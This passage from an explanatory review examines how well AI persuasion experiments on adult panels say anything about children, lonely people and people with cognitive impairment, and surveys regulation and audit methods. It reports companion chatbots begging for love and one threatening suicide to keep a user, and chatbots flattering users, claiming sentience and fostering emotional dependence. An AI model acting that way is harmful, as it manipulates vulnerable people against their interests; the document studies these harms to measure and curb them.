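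The Character.AI surveys covered people who had chosen to use the site. In the first, users with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it and told the chatbot more about themselves. This fits the idea that isolation leads people to chatbots. Users who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being, but more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. A single survey can't show what caused either pattern.

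The follow-up has an advantage because the researchers knew who had been using Character.AI heavily a year earlier. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use went with lower well-being and less time with other people. But heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, and the indirect link through continued use was very small. Because the researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, they can't tell whether using the chatbot led people to see their friends less or the reverse.

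The follow-up also lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific. The heaviest users and people who had been doing well were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for these losses, but the correction can't account for people who left for reasons the study didn't measure.

#### A direct comparison of more and less vulnerable people

Guingrich and Graziano divided the 78 people who had talked to Replika into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on their mental-health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other group.

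This result deserves some weight because the researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance. But a comparison of 31 people with 47 would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate. The outcome was also people's own judgement of how much Replika had helped or harmed their relationships. Someone could be easy to persuade about vaccines and still report accurately that a chatbot had made no difference to her friendships.

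Loneliness may be the wrong trait to measure. Lonelier participants were no more likely than others to think of Replika as human, but people who said at the start that they wanted someone to talk to were. Those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. Guingrich and Graziano note that chronic loneliness can make people distrustful and less keen to engage with others. A chronically lonely person might therefore be harder for a chatbot to win over than a sociable person who has just moved to a new city.

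#### Changing preferences without arguing

A chatbot can change what people want without arguing for the change. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute conversation. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it in future, even if they had asked for a person.

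Shi and colleagues also examined the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause than the link between long conversations and loneliness. But the finding concerns adults in general and doesn't show that isolated people's preferences shifted more than other people's.

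AI persuasion could still affect isolated people more in daily life. In the first Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks disclosed more to chatbots. If personal conversations change people's preferences, these users may be more exposed to that influence, even if they are no more susceptible to it.

Some companion chatbots also put direct pressure on the people who grow attached to them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

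This is manipulation by any ordinary definition, and the screenshots are good evidence that it happens. They can't show how often it works or on whom. The researchers looked for people in AI romances and had no comparison group, and some of the 16 had already left their companions. An attached user may well be easier to manipulate into staying for another hour, because the threat would mean nothing to someone who didn't care about the chatbot, but she wouldn't necessarily adopt the chatbot's position on immigration.

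Isolation could also make persuasion last longer, even if the initial effect is the same size. Most people who leave a persuasive conversation later hear the other side from a colleague, a partner or a friend, but an isolated person may not. Hackenburg and colleagues could have tested this in their follow-up months later by comparing isolated participants with others. Without such a comparison, it is not known how strongly AI persuades isolated people or how long the effect lasts.

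### People with cognitive impairment

Research on scams gives the best reason to think that cognitive impairment makes people easier to persuade. A scammer has to make someone believe a false story and act on it, often within one conversation. Most of the evidence concerns human scammers and older people, so it doesn't cover younger adults with brain injuries or learning disabilities.

Han, Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Mild Cognitive Impairment and Susceptibility to Scams in Old Age*, studied 730 older people without dementia. Those with mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline that leaves people largely independent, gave slightly riskier answers to questions about scams, including questions about habits such as listening to telemarketers. The answers were self-reported, and people whose memory is failing may not describe their habits accurately.

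Poor judgement about scams may appear before other signs of decline. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), Boyle, Yu and colleagues followed 935 older people who did not have dementia at the start. Over about six years, 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia, and those who had been less wary of scams were at higher risk, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores. Persuasion researchers who screen participants with a memory test could therefore admit some whose judgement has already begun to weaken.

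The same Chicago research group also tested people's behavior. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency and contacted 644 older people (average age about 86) by post, email and telephone with false alerts about their benefits.

| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not engage | 68.5% |
| Engaged but were sceptical | 15.1% |
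| Engaged without scepticism | 16.4% |

The people who engaged sceptically had the best cognitive scores and the least dementia, and those who engaged without scepticism had been the least aware of scams. This broadly supports a link between clear thinking and resistance. But the people who ignored the alerts had lower cognitive scores than the sceptics, and some of them may have forgotten the letter or never opened it. Cognitive decline can stop people from taking in a message at all, but it can also make them more vulnerable to one that reaches them. A chatbot set up by family on a tablet at home would reach them every day.

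#### AI-written scam emails

In 2025, the news agency Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested whether chatbots could help criminals deceive older people. They got several well-known chatbots to write phishing emails, which are meant to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link, and sent some of them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked.

The test shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, but it had no younger group for comparison. In an earlier experiment, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people who were not chosen for their age. About 54% clicked on emails that an AI system had written for them using information it found online, and about 12% clicked on junk-style phishing emails. Because the two tests used different emails and different kinds of volunteers, the older group's 11% click rate doesn't show that older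 people are more resistant, but it doesn't suggest that they are unusually easy to fool either.

The test also did not measure cognitive impairment. Age is a poor substitute, because most people in their seventies do not have dementia and some people in their fifties do. A retired accountant of 78 may be much better at spotting a false invoice than someone far younger. Older people who volunteer for a study of online scams may also be healthier and more alert than others their age. Even a well-designed test of emails would leave AI conversations largely unexamined, because a chatbot can answer each doubt as it comes up.

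The ChatGPT trial has a similar gap. Older participants ended it slightly more dependent on the chatbot, but the average age was about 40 and nearly half had full-time jobs, so we can infer very little from this result about an 85-year-old woman whose memory is failing.

#### Why impairment could work in either direction

To resist a misleading argument, a person often has to notice what it leaves out, remember what the chatbot claimed earlier and compare the two. Cognitive impairment can weaken each of these abilities, so it plausibly makes people more susceptible to AI persuasion. Research on scams makes this somewhat more likely, but no study has yet shown it with a chatbot.

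But some arguments persuade only people who can follow them. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people over a median of six exchanges, and someone who loses the thread after two may never reach the point that would have convinced him. A man with severe memory loss might agree with a chatbot in the morning and return to his old opinion by lunchtime. He would look very easy to persuade if researchers asked for his opinion straight away, but impossible to persuade if they waited until the next day.

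A person with memory loss could buy something, sign a form or send money because of a conversation they later forget. An experiment that recorded only changes of opinion could therefore miss most of the harm to people with memory loss. Researchers would also have to record what participants agreed to do during the conversation.

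## How much can results from the people who were tested say about those who were not?

An experiment that leaves out only a few percent of the population can still give a good estimate of the average effect on everyone. But it provides almost no information about the effect on the people it left out, and it can miss most of the serious harm.

### How wrong the average can be

Suppose that a share *p* of a chatbot's users belong to groups that an experiment excludes. Let *T* be the persuasive effect on the kind of people who take part, and *U* the effect on the excluded. The effect on the whole population is an average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

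**population effect = (1 − p) × T + p × U**

The experiment measures only T. Subtracting T from the population effect gives the amount it misses:

**error = p × (U − T)**

In a hypothetical experiment that excludes 5% of a chatbot's users, the chatbot's average effect is 4 points on included users and 12 points on excluded users. The average effect across all users is therefore 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 12 = 4.4 points. The experiment's estimate of 4 points is only 0.4 points too low, even though the effect on excluded users is three times as large.

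The error stays small with more realistic effects. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the average shift at around 10 points in the study that tested 19 models on British adults. For that figure to be off by one point, an excluded 5% of people would have to shift by 30 points on average. Rarer groups change the average even less. An estimated 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and if the effect on them were 50 points larger than on everyone else, the average would rise by less than 0.1 points.

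Leaving out ordinary adults who never join survey panels could distort the average much more than leaving out vulnerable people, because there are so many more of them. If they make up nine-tenths of users and the effect on them is 3 points, a panel result of 4 points is 0.9 points above the average for all users, which is more than twice the error from leaving out the vulnerable 5%.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose an experiment finds that users move an average of 4 points towards the chatbot's position, but it excludes two groups that each make up 5% of users. One of these groups would move 12 points towards the chatbot's position, and the other would move 4 points away from it. The average across all users is then also 4 points, so the study's estimate is right for the population but wrong for both excluded groups.

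### Why a small error can hide most of the harm

The same formula works for rates of serious harm, such as stopping a treatment that someone needs. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 users of the kind tested and one in 100 of the kind excluded. If a million people use it and 5% are of the excluded kind, it seriously harms 95 of the 950,000 users of the tested kind and 500 of the 50,000 others. The excluded kind then accounts for 84% of the cases.

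| | Average effect | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tested kind of user | 4 points | 1 per 10,000 |
| Excluded users | 12 points | 100 per 10,000 |
| All users | 4.4 points | 5.95 per 10,000 |
| Study's result as a share of the true figure | 91% | 17% |

The results for the average effect and the harm rate differ so much because the excluded users' average effect is only three times everyone else's, while their rate of harm is 100 times as high. If the excluded are 5% of users and their rate of harm is 19 times everyone else's, they account for half of all harm.

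The hundredfold difference is an assumption, and a larger persuasive effect might not be enough to produce it. Suppose that harm occurs only when someone's opinion shifts very far, and that individual shifts follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 4 points among tested users and 12 among excluded users. If the standard deviation is 5.7 points and harm begins at a shift of about 25, the rate of harm is one in 10,000 among tested users and one in 100 among excluded users. If the standard deviation is instead 20 points, and the harm threshold is set so that the tested users' rate is still one in 10,000, the excluded users' rate is only about 4.5 in 10,000.

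Differences in what people stand to lose could matter more than differences in susceptibility. If a chatbot convinces two people that antidepressants don't work, and only one of them depends on the drugs, that person may stop taking them and could suffer far more harm than the other, even if both changed their opinions by the same amount. A group can therefore suffer most of the harm without being unusually susceptible.

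Simon doubts that persuasive AI will have as much influence as some people fear, partly because it is hard to get people's attention. That is a good reason not to expect huge swings in elections, but it is much less reassuring about people who talk to a companion chatbot every evening, because the chatbot already has their attention.

### Why reweighting doesn't help

Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving some answers more weight. If people over 70 are 10% of users but only 2% of a sample, each one in the sample counts as 10 ÷ 2 = 5 people, and everyone else counts as slightly less than one. If the persuasive effect is 9 points on people over 70 and 4 on everyone else, the correction raises the estimated average from 4.1 to 4.5.

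Weighting the results to match the user population works only if the sample includes people from each group. If 14-year-olds are 2% of users and 0% of the sample, their weight would be 2 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Researchers could give 18-year-olds extra weight to stand in for them, but they would then be assuming that 14-year-olds respond as 18-year-olds do, which is what they wanted to find out.

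Including a few members of a group in the sample makes it possible in principle to estimate the effect on that group, but the estimate is often too imprecise to be useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants are severely depressed, and that five of them talk to the persuasive chatbot while the other five are in the control group. If the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the effect on this group is about 25 points. An estimate of 12 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −13 to 37 points. Giving these 10 people more weight would also amplify the random variation in their answers.

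Researchers also can't weight for traits they didn't measure, such as loneliness or memory. Weighting by age would give the right answer for people with dementia only if they responded like other people their age.

### What the numbers prove without assumptions

The results put limits on the population effect even without any assumptions about the excluded group. The treated and control groups start from about the same average, so the effect is the difference between their average final ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, that difference must lie between −100 and 100 points for excluded people.

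In the invented example, the tested 95% contribute 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points to the population effect. The excluded 5% contribute between −5 and 5 points:

**lowest possible population effect = 3.8 − 5 = −1.2**

**highest possible population effect = 3.8 + 5 = 8.8**

The study therefore can't prove that the chatbot moves the population towards its position, though an effect near −100 is hard to imagine. These limits are also calculated as if the 4 points were exact, and the margin of error in a real study would widen them.

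The experiment places informative limits on the effect in the whole population, but none on the effect in the excluded group, which could still be anything from −100 to 100. It is hardly more informative about harm. Among a million users, it would establish 95 cases in the tested group, but the excluded group could have anywhere from 0 to 50,000.

Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. If the effect on excluded people is between zero and three times the effect on tested people, the population effect is between 3.8 and 4.4 points. If the excluded group's rate of harm is at most 100 times the tested group's, the total is between 95 and 595 cases. But the experiment gives no basis for choosing three rather than six, or 100 rather than 1,000, and neither does the research on children, people in crisis, isolated people and people with cognitive impairment.

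### Extrapolating from similar people

Researchers can learn more by studying the people most similar to the excluded group and assuming the pattern continues. Suppose the effect is 5 points on 25-year-olds and 6.4 points on 18-year-olds, an increase of 0.2 points for each year younger. If the trend continued in a straight line, the effect would be 7 points on 15-year-olds and 8.2 on 9-year-olds.

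We can reasonably assume that the trend among adults continues in a straight line to a 17-year-old, because 18 is a legal boundary and people's thinking does not change abruptly when they reach it. The same assumption is poor for a 9-year-old, who may not follow the argument or may trust the chatbot in a way that no adult does.

The uncertainty also grows with distance from the ages tested. If researchers knew that the effect at 18 was exactly 6.4 points, but their data fit any decline from 0 to 0.4 points per year of age, their estimate would range from 6.4 to 7.6 points for 15-year-olds and from 6.4 to 10 for 9-year-olds. Both ranges assume that the trend continues in a straight line below 18.

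Extrapolating from mild to severe symptoms is risky. If the persuasive effect were 4 points on people without depression, 5 on those with mild symptoms and 6 on those with moderate symptoms, a researcher might predict 7 or 8 points for severe depression. But severe depression might make people much easier or much harder to persuade than that trend suggests. Extrapolating from mild anxiety to psychosis is even harder, because mild anxiety is not a weaker form of delusion.

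Researchers can partly test the method on adults. They could hide the results for people aged 18 to 24, predict them from the results for older people, and compare the prediction with the hidden results. If the prediction were far off, they would have a strong reason not to extend the trend to 17-year-olds. An accurate prediction would make the estimate for 17-year-olds more credible, but it would add little support to the estimate for 9-year-olds. A pattern found in one country may also not hold in another, as the Google DeepMind study's results from India suggest.

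### How Google uses the results

Google uses experiments on adult panels to help decide whether its models are safe enough to release. The company added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm.

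For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google tested manipulation on 610 UK-based participants from Prolific. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that could use manipulative tactics and 189 read flashcards, a design similar to that of the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Its results were well below the alert threshold, which is meant to warn Google that a model may be approaching the critical level. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation or any other critical level in the framework, and that it was acceptable to release.

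That conclusion is fairly reasonable if the worry is about someone using the model to manipulate the general public, because adding a small excluded group would probably not have changed the average much. But the test provides little evidence about harm to vulnerable people, for whom Google's account gives no separate results.

The sample was also too small to rule out rare harm even among ordinary adults. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nobody in a sample of *n* people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 421 people, that is 0.7%, or about 7,000 people per million. Google's researchers were not counting serious harms, but even a count of zero would have been consistent with a rate that high.

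Google DeepMind (2026) describes its experiments on people as the foundation of its tests for harmful manipulation. The company still considers the field immature, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) labels the manipulation level "exploratory". This version also introduces a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. Google applies this tier to weapons of mass destruction, AI research and models that might escape human control, but not yet to manipulation. A chatbot that seriously harmed a few hundred people in every million might belong in such a tier, even if it had little effect on most users.

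Google also has safety practices for risks outside the framework, and it monitors models after release, which could reveal harm to people who would never join a panel. It has expanded its reporting on manipulation from about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report to about 15 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Other developers treat persuasion differently in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role to Google's framework. It said it would address persuasion through other measures, including investigations of misuse and rules against using its products for political campaigning. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but made no commitments about them because it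 thought the capability was too poorly understood.

Under those two policies, evidence that a model was unusually good at persuading teenagers would not by itself have triggered extra safeguards. The companies could still have acted on it under other rules. Akbulut and colleagues note that both companies mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents such as model cards. xAI's approach is closer to Google's, since its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

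### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act protects many of the people whom persuasion experiments leave out. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

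Children clearly fall within the ban because of their age, and people with dementia because of their disability. A long-term mental illness can also count as a disability. A crisis that follows a divorce and passes within a month probably doesn't, and it is unclear whether loneliness is a "specific social situation". Article 5(1)(a) may protect people who are lonely or in a brief crisis, because it prohibits manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the person belongs to a vulnerable group.

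Experiments on adult panels are weak evidence for either the regulator or the company in a case under Article 5(1)(b), because a companion chatbot's average effect on adults, whether large or small, doesn't show whether it exploits 13-year-olds. Including 13-year-olds would help, but researchers can ethically test only for milder outcomes, so a regulator would have to argue separately that a shift of, say, 12 points on a rating scale was likely to lead to serious harm.

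The ban doesn't depend on experiments, however. Design documents might show that a company meant to exploit lonely pensioners, and chat records might show how a system pressured a particular child. Experiments would be most useful where a chatbot slightly raises the risk for many people. If 3% of depressed users stopped their treatment instead of 2%, nobody could tell from individual cases who would have stopped anyway. A comparison with a control group could reveal the difference, but few ethics boards would allow an experiment designed to produce it.

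Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that the main obstacle is enforcement. The harms often occur in private conversations, when people use a product in ways its maker did not intend, and they affect some users much more than others. Goutbeek also argues that studying these harms in a clinical setting would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which would block the research that regulators need. This may be a serious barrier to trials with psychiatric patients, but it is less clearly a barrier to studying whether a chatbot can change teenagers' views on school phone bans. Goutbeek proposes independent assessments of companion chatbots, modelled on Europe's safety ratings for new cars.

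People can also become vulnerable through using a chatbot, as Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*. Laws that rely on fixed categories of vulnerable people don't handle this well, and neither do one-off experiments. A woman might take part in a 15-minute study in January, when she has a busy social life and no attachment to any chatbot. If she relies on a companion chatbot for most of her conversation by June, her January result may be a poor guide to how easily the chatbot could persuade her then.

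## What can be learned without trying to persuade vulnerable people?

A chatbot's influence on a 14-year-old depends on what it tells her and how she responds. Researchers can learn much about what it tells her without involving a 14-year-old, by posing as one or having another model play one. To see how real people respond, they can read chat logs or compare people's social media posts from before and after they started using a chatbot. These methods don't measure susceptibility, because they don't give vulnerable people and others the same persuasive conversation. But they can show how chatbots treat vulnerable people over long, personal conversations, which a 15-minute experiment on panel members can't.

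### Fictional accounts

Researchers can create an account for a fictional person, type what that person might type and record the chatbot's replies. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced such research on chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Staff plan to create fictional accounts for people aged 13 to 17 and for adults, follow a fixed protocol, and record how sign-up works, how the chatbots reply and what safety features they have. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings shortly afterwards.

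Researchers could test whether a user's stated age changes a chatbot's replies by sending the same messages from two accounts, one listing the user's age as 15 and the other as 30. They would need to repeat the messages many times because chatbots vary their answers. A consistent difference in the replies would then have to come from the stated age. This would be sound causal evidence about the chatbot's behavior, but not about how its replies affect children.

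A Singapore government agency and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI have published a test that uses teenage personas. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 960 conversations from the public versions of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, and four general chatbots. A model wrote the messages of six invented people, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. Each was thinking about suicide in one version and planning it in another. A second model, GPT-5.4, then marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a hopeless belief or drawing the user away from other people.

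The companion apps averaged 10.6 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation with the teenagers who were thinking about suicide, and the general chatbots averaged 4.2. With the widow who was planning suicide, the companion apps averaged 29.2 and the general chatbots 7.7. Among the general chatbots, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 instances across all the personas and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

These counts depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but their review didn't test whether the model applied them correctly. The same concern applies to other automated judges. When Akbulut and colleagues checked their own automated judge of manipulative tactics, it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

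The choice of character on a companion app could matter too. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) avoided Character.AI's openly toxic characters because they could inflate the results, and still classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Liao and colleagues deliberately included a bully, which produced at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 86.7% of conversations, but their "best friend" character did so in 85.0%.

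Fictional accounts are probably the best way to find out what a product does when a child or a suicidal person uses it, because they test the product itself, including any age checks. They can't show how the product affects that person, since an invented user has no beliefs to change. The number of bad replies isn't a reliable measure of that effect either, since extra manipulative tactics did not make Google DeepMind's model significantly more persuasive on public policy.

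### Simulated users

Having a model play the user, as Liao and colleagues did, also lets researchers rerun a conversation with one thing changed. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 chatbots, accessed through their APIs. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which covers 106 situations involving 13- to 17-year-olds, and a model played the teenager. When a chatbot refused a request, for example, the researchers continued copies of the conversation in which the simulated teenager either accepted the refusal or applied emotional pressure.

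Across 32,555 conversations, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied. When instructions gave the user's age and told the chatbots to put safety first, they failed 24.9%. The instructions cut the failure rate for encouraging emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots handled indirect hints of suicide risk badly 52% of the time with or without them.

Without the special instructions, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug use also rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back. This is strong causal evidence, because the copies were identical up to that reply. But it shows the effect of a user on a chatbot, and AI persuasion experiments measure the opposite.

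#### Do chatbots treat vulnerable users differently?

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with simulated healthy adults. The patients had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or an insecure attachment style, and each pursued one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or leaning on the chatbot emotionally. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the chatbots' behaviour was most concerning towards users with psychosis and mania. It was significantly less concerning towards healthy users with the same six aims.

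If real chatbots do the same, experiments on panel members miss two possible differences. Vulnerable people may respond differently to a given conversation, and they may also get a worse one. A study that gave everyone the same script would detect only the difference in response.

The model playing the patient had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the scores show how badly a conversation can go, not what is typical. Clinicians rated about 80% of a sample of exchanges as broadly plausible or better. That is encouraging, but a conversation can seem plausible to a psychiatrist and still be unlike what most patients type.

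#### Simulated and real participants compared

Akbulut and colleagues ran their public policy task with both simulated and real participants, which allows a rare comparison of the two. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% to real people. When it was given only a persuasive goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%.

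The researchers think the gap probably arose because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. Their methods suggest it could also have arisen because they were free to push the model harder than in a study with people, since no human would read the replies. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations. The simulated participants also varied only in how much they knew and how readily they gave way, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately a model would simulate a lonely or depressed person.

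Some findings were the same in both settings. Orders to manipulate increased the use of manipulative tactics, and the most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. Simulations may therefore be fairly good at showing which of two chatbots behaves worse, but poor at showing how often either misbehaves. Halving a simulated rate wouldn't fix this, because the right correction could be quite different for a simulated 14-year-old than for a simulated adult.

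#### Asking a simulated person whether they changed their mind

Researchers could also measure persuasion by asking the simulated user to rate free bus travel before and after the chat, but there is little reason to trust the result. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tried to reproduce people's known tendency to disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, and some versions of the simulation produced the opposite result. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models matched the opinions of broad demographic groups but misrepresented particular subgroups. *CogManip* (2026), a manipulation test whose simulated users have psychological weaknesses, lists the emotional swings and stubbornness of real people among the things it may miss.

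For ordinary adults, researchers can compare a simulation with the results of real experiments and adjust it. No such results exist for 14-year-olds or people with dementia, so researchers can't check or adjust the simulation without first running the experiment it was meant to replace.

### Chat logs

Chat logs record people in real difficulty. Companies hold vast numbers of these logs, and some users donate their own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used models to rate the conversations and saw only statistics and summaries.

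They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. They distinguished conversations that could lead to this from conversations with signs that it had happened, such as a user ending a relationship because of a conspiracy theory or regretting sending a message Claude drafted.

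| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The last two rates are probably too low. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it, and someone who has adopted a false belief may not know it is false. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of a distorted belief got approving ratings more often than average. A company that waits for complaints would therefore miss many of these cases.

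#### Does this show that vulnerable people are more susceptible?

Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues found that more vulnerable users showed signs of disempowerment more often. We would expect this pattern if vulnerable people were more susceptible, though it doesn't prove that they are. The result deserves more weight than a count of bad replies because it concerns what happened to people.

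This is still weak evidence of causation. The ratings of vulnerability and harm came from the same text, and a user who says the police are following him may score highly on both. Nobody measured users' beliefs beforehand, so he may already have believed it when he opened the chat. People in crisis also tend to discuss their private lives, where the consequences of advice are easier to see than in a conversation about software. Finally, "at least moderate" covers a wide range, so Claude may have behaved worse with the most vulnerable users. In that case, they were exposed to stronger influence and were not necessarily less able to resist it.

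The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow a person from one week to the next. With users' permission, a company could combine logs with a short monthly questionnaire on loneliness and mood. That would at least show whether the vulnerability or the distorted belief came first.

#### Donated logs

Donated logs can cover months of one person's life. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80%.

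The way the researchers found these people limits what can be concluded from the figures. Some answered an appeal for people whom chatbots might have harmed, some came through a support group, and journalists referred others. This produces donation bias, because the people who come forward differ from those who don't. Someone who is still deluded is unlikely to volunteer for a study of harm, and so is someone who had a brief episode and forgot about it. The researchers also excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. Everyone left in the study had been deluded, so it can't show how common delusions are among heavy users, or how the chats of those who stayed well differed.

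Excerpts chosen for their harmful content can make a chatbot look worse than it usually is, because its answers vary. In a follow-up study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had models write new replies to the users' messages in 589 excerpts from the same collection of logs. In the original excerpts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed behaviour linked to delusions. When GPT-4o, which had written nearly two-thirds of the originals, answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. The researchers expected a drop because they had selected the excerpts for harmful content.

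The reruns also showed that failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added to the conversation. Most persuasion experiments would miss this increase because they stop after a handful of exchanges. But a rerun can't show how the user would have reacted to a better reply, because her next message in the log answered the old one.

### Comparing people before and after they start using a chatbot

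Some people take up a companion chatbot and others don't, and researchers can compare how the two groups change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified 3,451 people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum, and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in any Replika forum. Three comparison groups came from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general forums about films and cute animals. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, many of whom used Character.AI, but the analysis of posts covers only Replika.

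Replika users may have been lonelier from the start, so a direct comparison would be unfair. The researchers dealt with this by matching:

1. They fitted a statistical model that estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given how often they posted, which words they used, and how often their posts showed signs of loneliness, grief or mental illness. This estimate is called a propensity score.
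2. They sorted people into 100 bands by score and compared Replika users only with others in the same band.
3. They dropped people with extreme scores and bands with too few members, which left 70 bands and 1,984 Replika users.

They then subtracted the change in the matched group from the change among Replika users. Persuasion experiments use the same subtraction, but here nobody assigned the users at random. Software classified the posts, and the table gives the extra rise among Replika users in the share of posts with each sign of distress.

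| Sign of distress | Compared with ChatGPT-type users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 points | 0.58 points | 0.44 points |
| Depression | 1.28 points | 1.83 points | 1.67 points |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 points | 0.95 points | 0.61 points |

All nine differences are statistically significant, but treating them as effects of Replika assumes that the matched groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used it. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the groups had been following similar trends beforehand, but such a test can't rule out a sudden event that led someone to sign up. If one Replika user in ten had joined after a death or a breakup that would have raised their share of lonely posts by 5 points anyway, that would add 0.5 points to the group's average, which is about the size of the whole estimated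 effect on loneliness.

The starting date is another weakness, because the researchers used a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum, and that person may have been using the app for months by then. The later posts also include posts from those forums, where members often discuss why they wanted a companion. Some of the rise may therefore come from people having a new place to talk about loneliness rather than from their being lonelier.

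The method examines what happens to people over a full year, but the outcome is distress, not agreement with a chatbot's position, and the analysis doesn't compare vulnerable Replika users with others. Researchers could make that comparison with the same data if they split the users by how lonely their posts were in the first year.

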